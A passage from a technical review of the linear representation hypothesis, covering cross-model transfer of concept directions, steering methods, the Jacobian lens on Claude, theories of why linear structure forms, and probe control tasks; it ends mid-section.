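The sparsity result also varies across models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000. The largest needed only 21.5%, but that was about 286,000 neurons, an average of about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. That average is almost as large as the number of entries in the residual stream.

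With 4,600 of a layer's 21,504 neurons active, activity is far less sparse than the capacity theorem requires. Even the formula for unrestricted readout requires about 7,100 dimensions, ignoring constants, so later layers probably can't recover each neuron's contribution separately. They don't have to, because they can respond to directions that many neurons contribute to. A complete list of neurons would describe exactly what each perceptron adds to the residual stream, but researchers would still have to find out which combinations the later layers use.

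## Whether the same structure appears across model families, sizes and architectures

Even within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs varies widely with its size, so a result from one model may not hold in another. A concept may be a direction in one model but not in the other, or it may be a direction in both but at different angles to other concepts. Even if the geometry matches, a method tuned on the first model may fail on the second.

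Suppose three models store grammatical number and tense along these vectors:

| Model | Plural | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |

Models A, B and C all represent plural and past tense as directions. Rotating A's vectors by 90° gives B's, so A and B have the same geometry. But A's plural vector, (1, 0), doesn't work in B without that rotation, because adding it to B's activations pushes the text away from the past tense. No rotation turns A's vectors into C's, since the angle between the two concepts is 90° in A and 37° in C, but a different linear map does. And if B's activations are ten times as long as A's, even a correctly rotated steering vector may be too short to have an effect.

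A linear map between two models' representations doesn't show that either model stores a concept as a direction, because linear maps can also match other shapes. For example, a rotation can map a circle of weekdays in one model onto a circle of weekdays in the other.

### The same concept in several families

Sentiment is one of the more widely studied concepts. Lee and colleagues list two studies that report directions for it in GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT, Pythia and Llama 3. Another study found directions for political perspective, from liberal to conservative, in Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, though Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama.

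The loops for weekdays and the helix for numbers also recur across model families, so in these cases whether a representation is straight or curved seems to depend more on the concept than on the model. The angles between concepts are less consistent. Park and colleagues found that ordinary angles reflected the concepts' meanings in Llama 2 but not in Gemma 2B.

### Moving a fact's subject between models

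In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model can use another's activations in place of its own. A model that reads "The capital of Germany is" answers "Berlin". They converted a second model's activation at "France" and substituted it for the first model's activation at "Germany". The transfer succeeded if the answer became "Paris".

The conversion is

z_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A),

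where z_A is the donor's activation, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average activations at such subjects, R is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), and s is one number that matches the overall spread. For example, let the donor's average be (1, 1) and its activation for France (3, 1). The difference is (2, 0). A quarter turn gives (0, 2), a scale of 0.5 gives (0, 1), and adding a recipient average of (4, 4) gives (4, 5). A direct formula gives R and s from fewer than 5,000 facts.

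Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs from 12 models in eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The median success rate was 41%, and every pair fell between 34% and 46%. Random and shuffled rotations reached at most 2.2%. When the recipient's own activation for "France" replaced the one for "Germany", the median was 55%, so most of the shortfall from 100% does not come from the conversion. Later tokens may already contain information about Germany from earlier layers.

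Since a rotation preserves angles and relative distances, this is evidence that separately trained models arrange such subjects similarly. Yao and colleagues had asked for this kind of recurrence before researchers treat cosines as more than a fact about one model. Rotating from one model to another through a third kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy. A rotation restricted to 256 dimensions per model kept 74%.

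The match may be only approximate. Ridge regression, which can change angles as well as rotate, did significantly worse than the rotation in 11 of the 20 pairs and better in one. But this is weak evidence that the angles match exactly, because ridge regression tends to produce outputs that are too small. A rescaled version did better than the rotation in four pairs and worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 13. The experiment covers only 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and only facts that both models already knew.

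### Moving probes and steering vectors within a family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred sets of features between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. They fitted a map in each direction between the two residual streams, each made up of a matrix and a constant shift. To apply the smaller model's probe to the larger model, they mapped the larger model's activation into the smaller model's space. To reuse the smaller model's steering vector, they mapped the vector into the larger model's space. This follows the rule that displacements, such as steering vectors, transform differently from probes.

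To see how much the maps preserve, they ran the first layers of one model, mapped the activations into a second model and ran its remaining layers. The table shows the resulting prediction error (lower is better).

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
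| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Only one combination, GPT-2 small into medium, did about as well as the smaller model alone. The others did worse than both of their original models, so these linear maps lose information that the models use. Part of the loss is unavoidable because the models' residual streams differ in size. GPT-2 small's has 768 dimensions and GPT-2 medium's has 1,024, so a linear map from small to medium can span at most 768 of medium's dimensions.

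Individual directions often still worked when transferred to another model. On average over eight yes-or-no classification tasks, probes from Pythia 70M were about as accurate on the 160M model as probes trained on it directly. Transferred vectors for steering Gemma 2 to answer in another language worked about as well as vectors computed in the target model for some languages, but barely worked for others. They tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

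Chen and colleagues also sorted the features of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder by whether they stayed active when another model rewrote a sentence to keep its structure but change its content. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Most features for meaning transferred either well or badly, with few in between. An average for a pair of models therefore hides large differences between concepts.

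All of this evidence comes from within model families. In a summary of research on how models represent family trees, IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, reports that models of similar design aligned better, but that models from different families could also be aligned.

### Three steering methods on 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies had used only a handful of models. Whether a method works may depend on much more than the geometry of concepts, such as which layer it changes and by how much. None of the three simply adds a concept's direction, so their failures are mainly evidence against the methods rather than the linear representation hypothesis.

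The first, DoLa, reads token probabilities from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen most by the final layer. It assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually. Its inventors had reported results only for the first Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues measured how much of the probability given to a set of possible answers went to the true ones, on questions from TruthfulQA:

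| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 |

DoLa clearly helped two families, made almost no difference in several others and harmed Qwen 2. Even Pythia, which gained on one test of factual accuracy, fell from 51% to 48% on a second. Da Silva and colleagues found that true and false answers began to gain probability at the same layer, so comparing the final layer with an earlier one did little to separate them.

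The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, serve the same purpose. A function vector, in its original form, sums the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for the task. A task vector is an activation copied from a prompt with five examples into a prompt with none. Da Silva and colleagues tested task vectors and this original form of function vectors on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. They counted how often each method recovered most of the accuracy the same model achieves with five examples.

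| Method | Recovers at least 50% | Recovers at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% of model–task combinations | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

Searching for better settings more than doubled the number of function vectors that recovered at least 90%. Many of the failures therefore came from reusing settings that suited another model. In Mistral v0.3 7B, for example, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. But nearly half of the combinations still recovered less than 90% with the best settings.

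No model family was reliable throughout. Da Silva and colleagues found function vectors unreliable in Mistral v0.3 7B and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for example, and task vectors unreliable in Pythia 6.9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Translation out of English worked poorly in many models. Post-training tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' depth, number of heads, vocabulary size and other design choices, but found nothing that explained the differences. The training data also differed between models, and they could not test its effect.

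In *Steering the Language Axis*, by contrast, adding a language direction worked across several model families. A vector for a whole task has to trigger a series of later steps, any of which may work differently in another model.

### What changes with size

The evidence on size is mixed and covers few concepts. Xiong's attribute directions improved with size in Llama 3, while Nguyen and Leng's truthfulness direction got somewhat worse and then much better as Llama 2 models grew. But in Gemma 3, the reversal that Lampinen and colleagues observed during role-play grew with size, so a fixed truth direction was less reliable in the larger models.

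A linear probe may score higher on a larger model because the model encodes more information, not because its representations are more linear. Suppose a linear probe and a nonlinear one score 70% and 72% on a small model but 85% and 95% on a large one. The linear probe then misses a larger share of the available information in the large model, even though its score is higher. Gurnee and Tegmark compared the two kinds of probe on places in Llama 2 70B and found a gap of only two points. Testing whether linearity itself changes with size would require repeating the comparison at every size.

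Size also matters for transfer. Cheng and colleagues tested four same-family pairs in both directions, and transfer worked better from the smaller model to the larger in every pair. For Qwen 2.5, it succeeded 45% of the time from 7B to 14B and 37% from 14B to 7B. Chen and colleagues found that mapping from a smaller model to a larger one reduced the receiving model's performance more than mapping the other way. The results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues used only facts that both models knew, whereas predicting ordinary text draws on everything the larger model has learned.

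### Directions for words in Claude

Most of the models so far are much smaller than the leading ones. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, all released in late 2025. Their method, the Jacobian lens, assigns a direction at each layer to every token in the vocabulary. It measures how a tiny change to an activation at layer ℓ changes the last layer's activations at the same token and later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J_ℓ, and the directions are the rows of

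W_U J_ℓ,

where W_U is the matrix that converts the last activation into token scores. An activation's projection on the "spider" row estimates how strongly it disposes the model to say "spider", now or later.

The lens produces a direction for every token, whether or not the model uses it, so the evidence has to come from interventions. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out "spider" without writing it. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the spider and ant directions in the activation. An activation with 3 units of spider and 0.5 of ant, for example, would end up with 0.5 of spider and 3 of ant, while everything perpendicular to the two directions stayed the same. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Haiku, 70% in Sonnet and 70% in Opus. If Opus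 is the largest of the three, the effect levelled off with size, but Anthropic has not published their sizes.

Swapping the unspoken concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model works out the animal first, and it counts against the possible objection that the spider direction already contains some of the direction for "8".

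Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of question, such as those about a country's capital or language. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Claude may process small numbers without these directions, or may represent them in a form that doesn't match its number tokens, such as a helix like the one in open-weight models.

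A second experiment addresses the difference between reading a concept and finding what the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues computed ordinary concept vectors by averaging activations, then split each into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it brought the intended word into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same strength, did so in 5%. Most of a difference-in-means direction may therefore contribute little to what the model reports.

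The remainder may matter for other tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model must also represent the language in some form that the swap doesn't change, which fits the finding in *Steering the Language Axis* that removing a language direction doesn't fully erase the language.

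These experiments extend the weak claim to much more capable models, at least for concepts with a one-token name. They don't test the strong claim, because sparse sums of lens directions account for at most 10% of the variance in an activation.

### Repeating the Claude experiments on open models

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who had led the Othello study, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) found the main claim convincing and reported a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. The tests with several languages and typos succeeded, but those on arithmetic and planning rhymes failed, possibly because of an error in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

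The test with unspoken concepts seemed to work weakly, until a comparison showed that swapping the answers directly always worked better. Nanda suggests that the model may represent "France" as a French component plus a country component, and "Paris" as the same French component plus a capital component. Replacing France with China would then change the answer to Beijing in a single step, without the model looking up China's capital. The difference in timing makes this explanation unlikely for Claude, but it remains plausible for Qwen, which may have been given questions that were too easy.

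The results also depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda found that one meaning "what does it mean" tended to appear in the lens on ambiguous sentences. A model without such a token might represent the same thing, but the lens would have no direction for it. Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting models, now provides lenses for models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, which makes them easier to compare.

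### Beyond the standard transformer

Linear structure doesn't require a transformer. Mikolov and colleagues found constant vector differences between paired words in a recurrent network, although some small recurrent networks encode information in a vector's length instead of its direction.

Mixture-of-experts models are transformers in which a router sends each token through only a few of many perceptrons, called experts. Steering them could produce sudden jumps. If the router uses one expert when the projection onto the steered direction is below 1 and another when it is above 1, moving from 0.9 to 1.1 changes which weights process the token. There is little evidence on such models. McCoy and colleagues rebuilt the activations of one, GPT-OSS 20B, as sums of word–role vectors. Nanda fitted a lens to another, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with only four prompts and found reasonable results, but did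 not check them carefully. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of files, includes lenses for two smaller Qwen models of this type. However, fitting a lens does not test linearity, because the procedure returns directions for any model.

State-space models summarise the earlier text in a state of fixed size, which they update after each token. Diffusion language models start from masked or noisy text and refine many positions at once over several steps. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists no findings for either type, but it leaves out research that tests linear structure without naming the hypothesis, so such tests may exist. A test on a state-space model would have to cover the state as well as the residual stream. A test on a diffusion model would have to specify the refinement step, because a direction that works on nearly finished text might fail on text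 that is still mostly masked.

### Where the gaps are

The table combines the findings Lee and colleagues list with the later results. A dash means that neither includes a test, though others may have run one. An entry may rest on a single model and layer. Llama has an entry for every concept except the last, while Qwen and Claude, which are closer to current practice, have few.

| Concept | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen | GPT-2 or GPT-J | Pythia | Claude |
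|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and grammatical forms | Directions | – | Directions | – | – | – | – |
| Sentiment | Direction | – | – | – | Direction | Direction | – |
| Political perspective | Direction | Direction | – | – | – | – | – |
| Truth | Direction, varies with the text | – | Direction, reverses in role-play | Direction | – | – | – |
| Categories | Directions | Directions for attributes | Directions | Predicted geometry absent for mathematics | – | – | – |
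| Weekdays and months | Loops | Loops | – | – | Loops | – | – |
| Numbers | Helix | – | – | – | Helix | Helix | Word swaps work poorly |
| Places and dates | Linearly readable, dates on a curve | – | – | – | Years on a curve | Linearly readable | – |
| Unspoken steps in reasoning | – | – | – | Mixed | – | – | Swaps often work |

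## Why linear structure forms, and for which concepts to expect it

Researchers can't test every concept in every model, but a theory of why linear structure forms could predict the missing entries in that table, including where such structure should be absent. Some theories start from the task of predicting the next token, and others from the statistics of text.

### Text built from yes-or-no concepts

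In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues assume a simplified model of text with several hidden concepts, each with the value 0 or 1. Each combination of values corresponds to a different next token. The text so far settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female.

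As in the theory of word pairs, let λ be the last activation and γ a token's output vector. Softmax is the function that converts the scores λ · γ into probabilities. Suppose that in every text that leaves gender open, the model gives "queen" over "king" the same odds as "woman" over "man". The logarithm of the odds is the difference in scores, so for each of these texts

λ · [(γ("queen") − γ("king")) − (γ("woman") − γ("man"))] = 0.

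The two displacements can therefore differ only in directions perpendicular to all these activations, so they are equal within the space that the activations span. The theorem requires constant odds, which the model would learn if gender were independent of every other concept. It does not cover texts that determine gender. If both genders are equally common, the part of the displacement that the theorem covers is zero, so the theorem does not determine the direction.

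### What training adds

When a text makes gender clear, words of the other gender should have a probability of zero. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, and cross-entropy, the usual training objective, keeps improving as the probability of the correct token rises. Training therefore keeps widening the gap in scores between words of the two genders.

For example, suppose the activation is (1, 0) when the next word must be female and (−1, 0) when it must be male. Before training, let the displacement from "king" to "queen" be (0, 1) and the displacement from "man" to "woman" be (0, −1), the opposite direction. Only the first entry affects the probabilities, so each step of gradient descent increases the first entry of both displacements and leaves the second unchanged. When they reach (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine is 0.98. The first entries keep growing, though more and more slowly, so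 the cosine approaches 1.

Jiang and colleagues prove this for any two different activations that stay fixed. If the activations also change during training, and all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the activations aligns with the displacements too. The displacement from "king" to "queen" could then serve as a steering vector without conversion. This may be why the ordinary inner product worked about as well as the causal one in Llama 2.

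The proofs cover only a simplified part of training, with texts that determine a single concept. In broader simulations, with three to seven concepts and random dependencies among them, displacements for the same concept had an average cosine of at least 0.97. In Llama 2, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence aligned more closely with the displacements of related word pairs than with those of unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

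For any model that ends in a softmax, this theory predicts a direction for each two-valued concept whose value some texts fully determine. It predicts little about weekdays, because although seven days could be coded as three yes-or-no concepts, few texts would settle one of these and leave the others open. The theory also assumes, unrealistically, that each combination of concept values has its own token, which would require over a million tokens for 20 concepts. However, linear structure survived in simulations that left out some of the combinations and texts.

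### Concepts with more than two values

In March 2025, a new theorem removed both of these restrictions. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, allow concepts with any number of values and let different combinations produce the same text. Under their conditions, the last activation is approximately

A (log p₁, log p₂, …) + b,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of concept values, given the text, and the matrix A and vector b are the same for every text. The activation is thus linear in the logarithms of these probabilities, not in the concepts' values. If a text is French with probability 0.9 and Spanish with probability 0.1, the two logarithms are −0.11 and −2.30. Liu and colleagues derive concept directions, linear probes and steering vectors from the matrix A.

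The theorem's conditions are strict. There must be a set of tokens such that the differences between their output vectors span the whole space. The text and the next token together must almost determine the concepts, but replacing one token in the set with another must hardly change the concepts' probabilities. "King" and "queen" can't both be in the set, because after "The ruler of a kingdom is a" the choice between them settles gender. The theorem therefore suits concepts that the earlier text has already settled, such as its language or topic, better than concepts that the next word decides.

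Nor does it favour lines over other shapes. The matrix could give each weekday its own direction or place all seven on a circle.

### All models or none

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that two models that make exactly the same predictions must share some kinds of linear structure. In the simplest case, if both models assign the same probability to every next token after every text, then one model's last activations h′ are an invertible matrix M times the other's, h.

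Suppose that in the first model, adding the question "What is the written language?" to a text changes the activation in a linear way, from h to Bh + c, for every text. In the second model, the activation after the question is then

M(Bh + c) = (MBM⁻¹)h′ + Mc,

which is a linear function of h′ plus a constant. So either both models have this property, which Marconato and colleagues call relational linearity, or neither does. The same holds for a kind of linear probing that follows from it.

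The theorem covers only the parts of the vectors that affect the probabilities, and some parts may not. For example, if the third entry of every activation is 0, the third entries of the output vectors have no effect. One model could then have the parallel displacements (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) for two word pairs. Another could have (1, 0, 5) and (2, 0, −5), which have a cosine of −0.84, and make identical predictions. Parallel displacements are nevertheless common in trained models, so Marconato and colleagues infer that something besides the predictions, such as the number of dimensions or the training method, restricts which models we see. The effect of gradient descent that Jiang and colleagues describe is one candidate.

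The theorem requires models to share a vocabulary and assign identical probabilities. Separately trained models don't assign exactly the same probabilities, and the theorem doesn't cover models whose predictions are only close. It also doesn't establish whether all the models that meet its conditions have a given property or none do, so it can help explain why linear structure recurs across models but not why it forms.

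### Capitals but not chief executives

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for relational linearity in real models. They took the activation s of a subject such as "Miles Davis" at a middle layer and the last layer's activation o just before the answer, "trumpet". For eight examples of a relation, they measured how small changes in s would change o, and averaged the results into a matrix W. Their approximation is

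o ≈ βWs + b,

where the number β corrects for W's tendency to understate the change. The map is faithful for a subject if it gives the same first token as the model.

In GPT-J, 48% of the 47 relations had a map that was faithful for most subjects. For the relation between companies and their chief executives, no method was faithful more than 6% of the time, even though the model named 69 chief executives correctly. Relations whose answers are names of people or companies failed most often. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

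A relation can pass this test without having a direction of its own, because a matrix can shift "France" and "Japan" by different amounts in different directions. A constant offset, as in the word-vector analogies, was much less faithful. But the successful maps capture something the model uses, because Hernandez and colleagues could invert them to change the subject's activation so that the model gave a different musician's instrument.

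### How often facts occur in training text

Capitals also appear next to their countries far more often than most executives appear next to their companies. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subjects and objects of 24 relations occur together in the training text of three models. They measured linearity by how often an edit based on the linear map changed the model's answer as intended. This success rate averaged over 90% once a relation's pairs had occurred together often enough:

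| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | About 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | About 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, the success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object occur together, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject occurs and 0.59 for the object. The threshold applied throughout training, and relations that met it were already linear after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the total. The correlation therefore doesn't arise just because earlier checkpoints are worse overall.

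A model can recall a fact without storing it linearly. OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits that assumed a linear representation worked only 44% of the time. Each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data.

None of this shows that frequency is the cause. Common relations may also be easier to learn, have fewer possible answers or involve better-known subjects. Researchers could separate these explanations by training two models on the same text, except that one sees many more sentences pairing companies with their executives. Merullo and colleagues propose manipulating training data in future work, and Lee and colleagues list causation as an open question.

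Merullo and colleagues also tried to predict frequency from linearity. They fitted a formula on OLMo and used it to estimate how often objects occurred in GPT-J's training text. The estimates were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for guessing the average. Estimates of co-occurrence were barely better than guessing the average, although co-occurrence correlated more strongly with linearity than object frequency did.

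### What a name already evokes

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link with co-occurrence. Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with how often the object occurs. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the measures of linearity, frequency and correlation all differ.

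A better predictor, with a correlation of 0.74, did not use the relation. Rohweder and colleagues adapted the Jacobian lens that Anthropic's researchers had used on Claude. Their version estimates what a name such as "France" makes the model inclined to say after the neutral prompt "France is known for". They then checked how highly the lens ranked the model's answer to the actual question, such as "Paris", with 1 as the highest rank.

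| Relation | Subjects per answer | Faithfulness | Median rank of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to sport | 64 | 95% | 17 |
| Landmark to continent | 189 | 92% | 270 |
| Country to capital | 1.0 | 88% | 7 |
| Person to university | 1.3 | 59% | 24,000 |
| Star to constellation | 12 | 47% | 3,200 |
| Country to currency | 1.3 | 40% | 31,000 |
| Person to father | 1.0 | 7% | 5,100 |
| Company to chief executive | 1.0 | 5% | 32,000 |

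Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation is linear to the extent that the subject's representation already evokes the answer. This is compatible with frequency having an effect, since a name may evoke whatever often appears alongside it in the training text.

The exceptions in the table also show that faithfulness depends on more than linearity. A map can succeed on continents while using little information from the landmark's name, because there are only a few possible answers. For universities, the test checks only the first token, and 54 of the model's 91 answers began with "University". Confusing names may partly explain the constellation result. The lens associated the star "rho01 Cnc" with manufacturing, where CNC means computerized numerical control.

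The correlation was lower in the six other models, between 0.43 and 0.69. In Qwen3 8B, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt. Rohweder and colleagues added a line break to that model's prompt after seeing a low value. They also cite Valer and colleagues (2026), who found that relational linearity varies with the model, layer and phrasing of the relation. The evidence that salience matters is good, but the exact strength of the relationship is uncertain.

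### Statistics that produce circles

Co-occurrence can also explain curved shapes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) begins with word-vector models, which learn only from how often words occur near each other. In these models, the dot product of two words' vectors roughly matches a score that is high when the words occur together more often than expected by chance.

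Suppose this score is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0) for spring, (0, 1) for summer, (−1, 0) for autumn and (0, −1) for winter have these scores as their dot products, and they lie on a circle. Points on a line can't match the scores, because each season would have to be at 1 or −1 to have a product of 1 with itself, and the product of two neighbours would then be 1 or −1 instead of 0.

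The circle arises because the score depends only on how far apart two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and show that it approximately holds for months in real text. They prove that this symmetry makes each coordinate of a word's vector a wave over the calendar. For sequences with two ends, such as years, the result is an open curve. The longest waves give its overall shape, and the shorter ones add ripples. A linear probe can recover the year by combining these waves, and its estimate gets more precise with each wave it includes. This explains how dates can lie on a curve and still be linearly readable, as in Llama 2.

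The proofs apply to word-vector models, but with one fitted parameter, which sets how fast co-occurrence falls with distance, the predicted shapes also closely matched language model activations.

Unlike Merullo and colleagues, Karkada and colleagues also changed the training text. After they removed every sentence containing two month names, the months' word vectors still formed a circle when they had a moderate number of dimensions, because other words carry the same information. For example, if "snow" occurs more often near "December" and "January" than near "July", the vectors for the winter months become more similar. Months therefore don't need to appear together in a sentence for the circle to form, at least in word-vector models. The same might be true of factual relations.

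By contrast, Korchinski and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Karkada and colleagues, derive constant offsets when a few discrete, weakly correlated variables drive co-occurrence. Together, the two results suggest that we should expect constant offsets for properties such as gender and number, which vary fairly independently of the rest of a word's meaning, and curves for ordered properties such as dates.

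But a circle in the activations may consist of several separate features rather than one circular feature. Prieto and colleagues, in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), find that the arrangement of features for months reflects which of them tend to be active together. They take this as a sign of separate features in superposition rather than a true feature manifold. This resembles the interpretation of the weekday ring as seven separate features. Language statistics can explain the circle of months under either interpretation, so this explanation doesn't settle whether the model treats the time of year as continuous.

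### The last layer and the middle ones

Like the theory of word pairs, the theorems by Jiang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Marconato and colleagues apply only to the last layer. Yet, as Lee and colleagues point out, experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Probing and steering for sentiment work best there and less well towards the end. Readings of place and time stop improving about halfway through the model. The non-linear representations in the survey by Lee and colleagues came most often from the last layer.

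An experiment by Hernandez and colleagues suggests why linear structure might fade in later layers. In GPT-J, the linear map from athletes to their sports worked well from layers 7 to 17, then became much less faithful. When the researchers removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport came directly after the athlete's name, faithfulness kept improving in later layers. They propose that late layers discard information about the subject to make room for information about the next token.

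If so, part of the mismatch comes from comparing different concepts. At the name "Lionel Messi" in "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the last layer has to predict "plays", so the theorems give no reason to expect a direction for football there. They would apply to football at the word "of", where the sport is the next token. A fair test would follow one concept through all the layers, at positions where it determines the next token and at positions where it doesn't.

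This would still not explain why the middle layers are linear. One proposal, similar to Elhage and colleagues' early argument, is that networks tend to store information where later layers can easily retrieve it. Lee and colleagues consider this proposal largely speculative.

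## What evidence would count against linearity

Researchers can test a theory of why linear structure forms only if they can tell when that structure is absent, and the usual experiments rarely let them. A linear probe can succeed on information the model never uses, and it can fail because its labels describe the wrong concept. Comparing the probe with a nonlinear method doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because a flexible enough method can make almost any account fit the model.

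### High scores that mean little

When a probe reads parts of speech with 97% accuracy, it may have found them in the activations, or it may have learned from its training examples which words are nouns and which are verbs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used for parts of speech, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. These tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model:

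| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could have got most of its score by memorising. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 compared with 31.4).

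A high score on random tags can depend on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that seemed, by other measures, to learn little itself, but it still scored 74.5% on a control task. The paper attributes this to the activations encoding which word is present, since a random tag depends only on the word. Control tasks therefore measure how easily a probe can use the activations to look up each word's tag.

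Researchers have since designed controls for more specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching with each activation will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only their position. To control for this, the paper trains other probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

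A low score can mislead as well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?* (a different Garg from the co-author of the capacity theorem), compares each score with a floor, which is what simple parts of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input could predict. The useful number is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies, moving to a different kind of data lowered a probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's score was 78% of the way from floor to ceiling before the change and 82% after it. The new data contained less information, but the representation had not got worse. Someone who saw only the raw scores might have concluded that the model no longer represented the concept linearly.

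### Combinations the model has no use for

Even a selective probe on a well-chosen set of texts can detect information the model doesn't use. Suppose half of a set of statements about cities begin with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:", and half of each group contain "not". In Llama 2 13B, linear probes can detect almost perfectly whether a statement does exactly one of two things, begin with "Alice:" or contain "not" (the exclusive-or of the two), although the model has no obvious reason to compute this.

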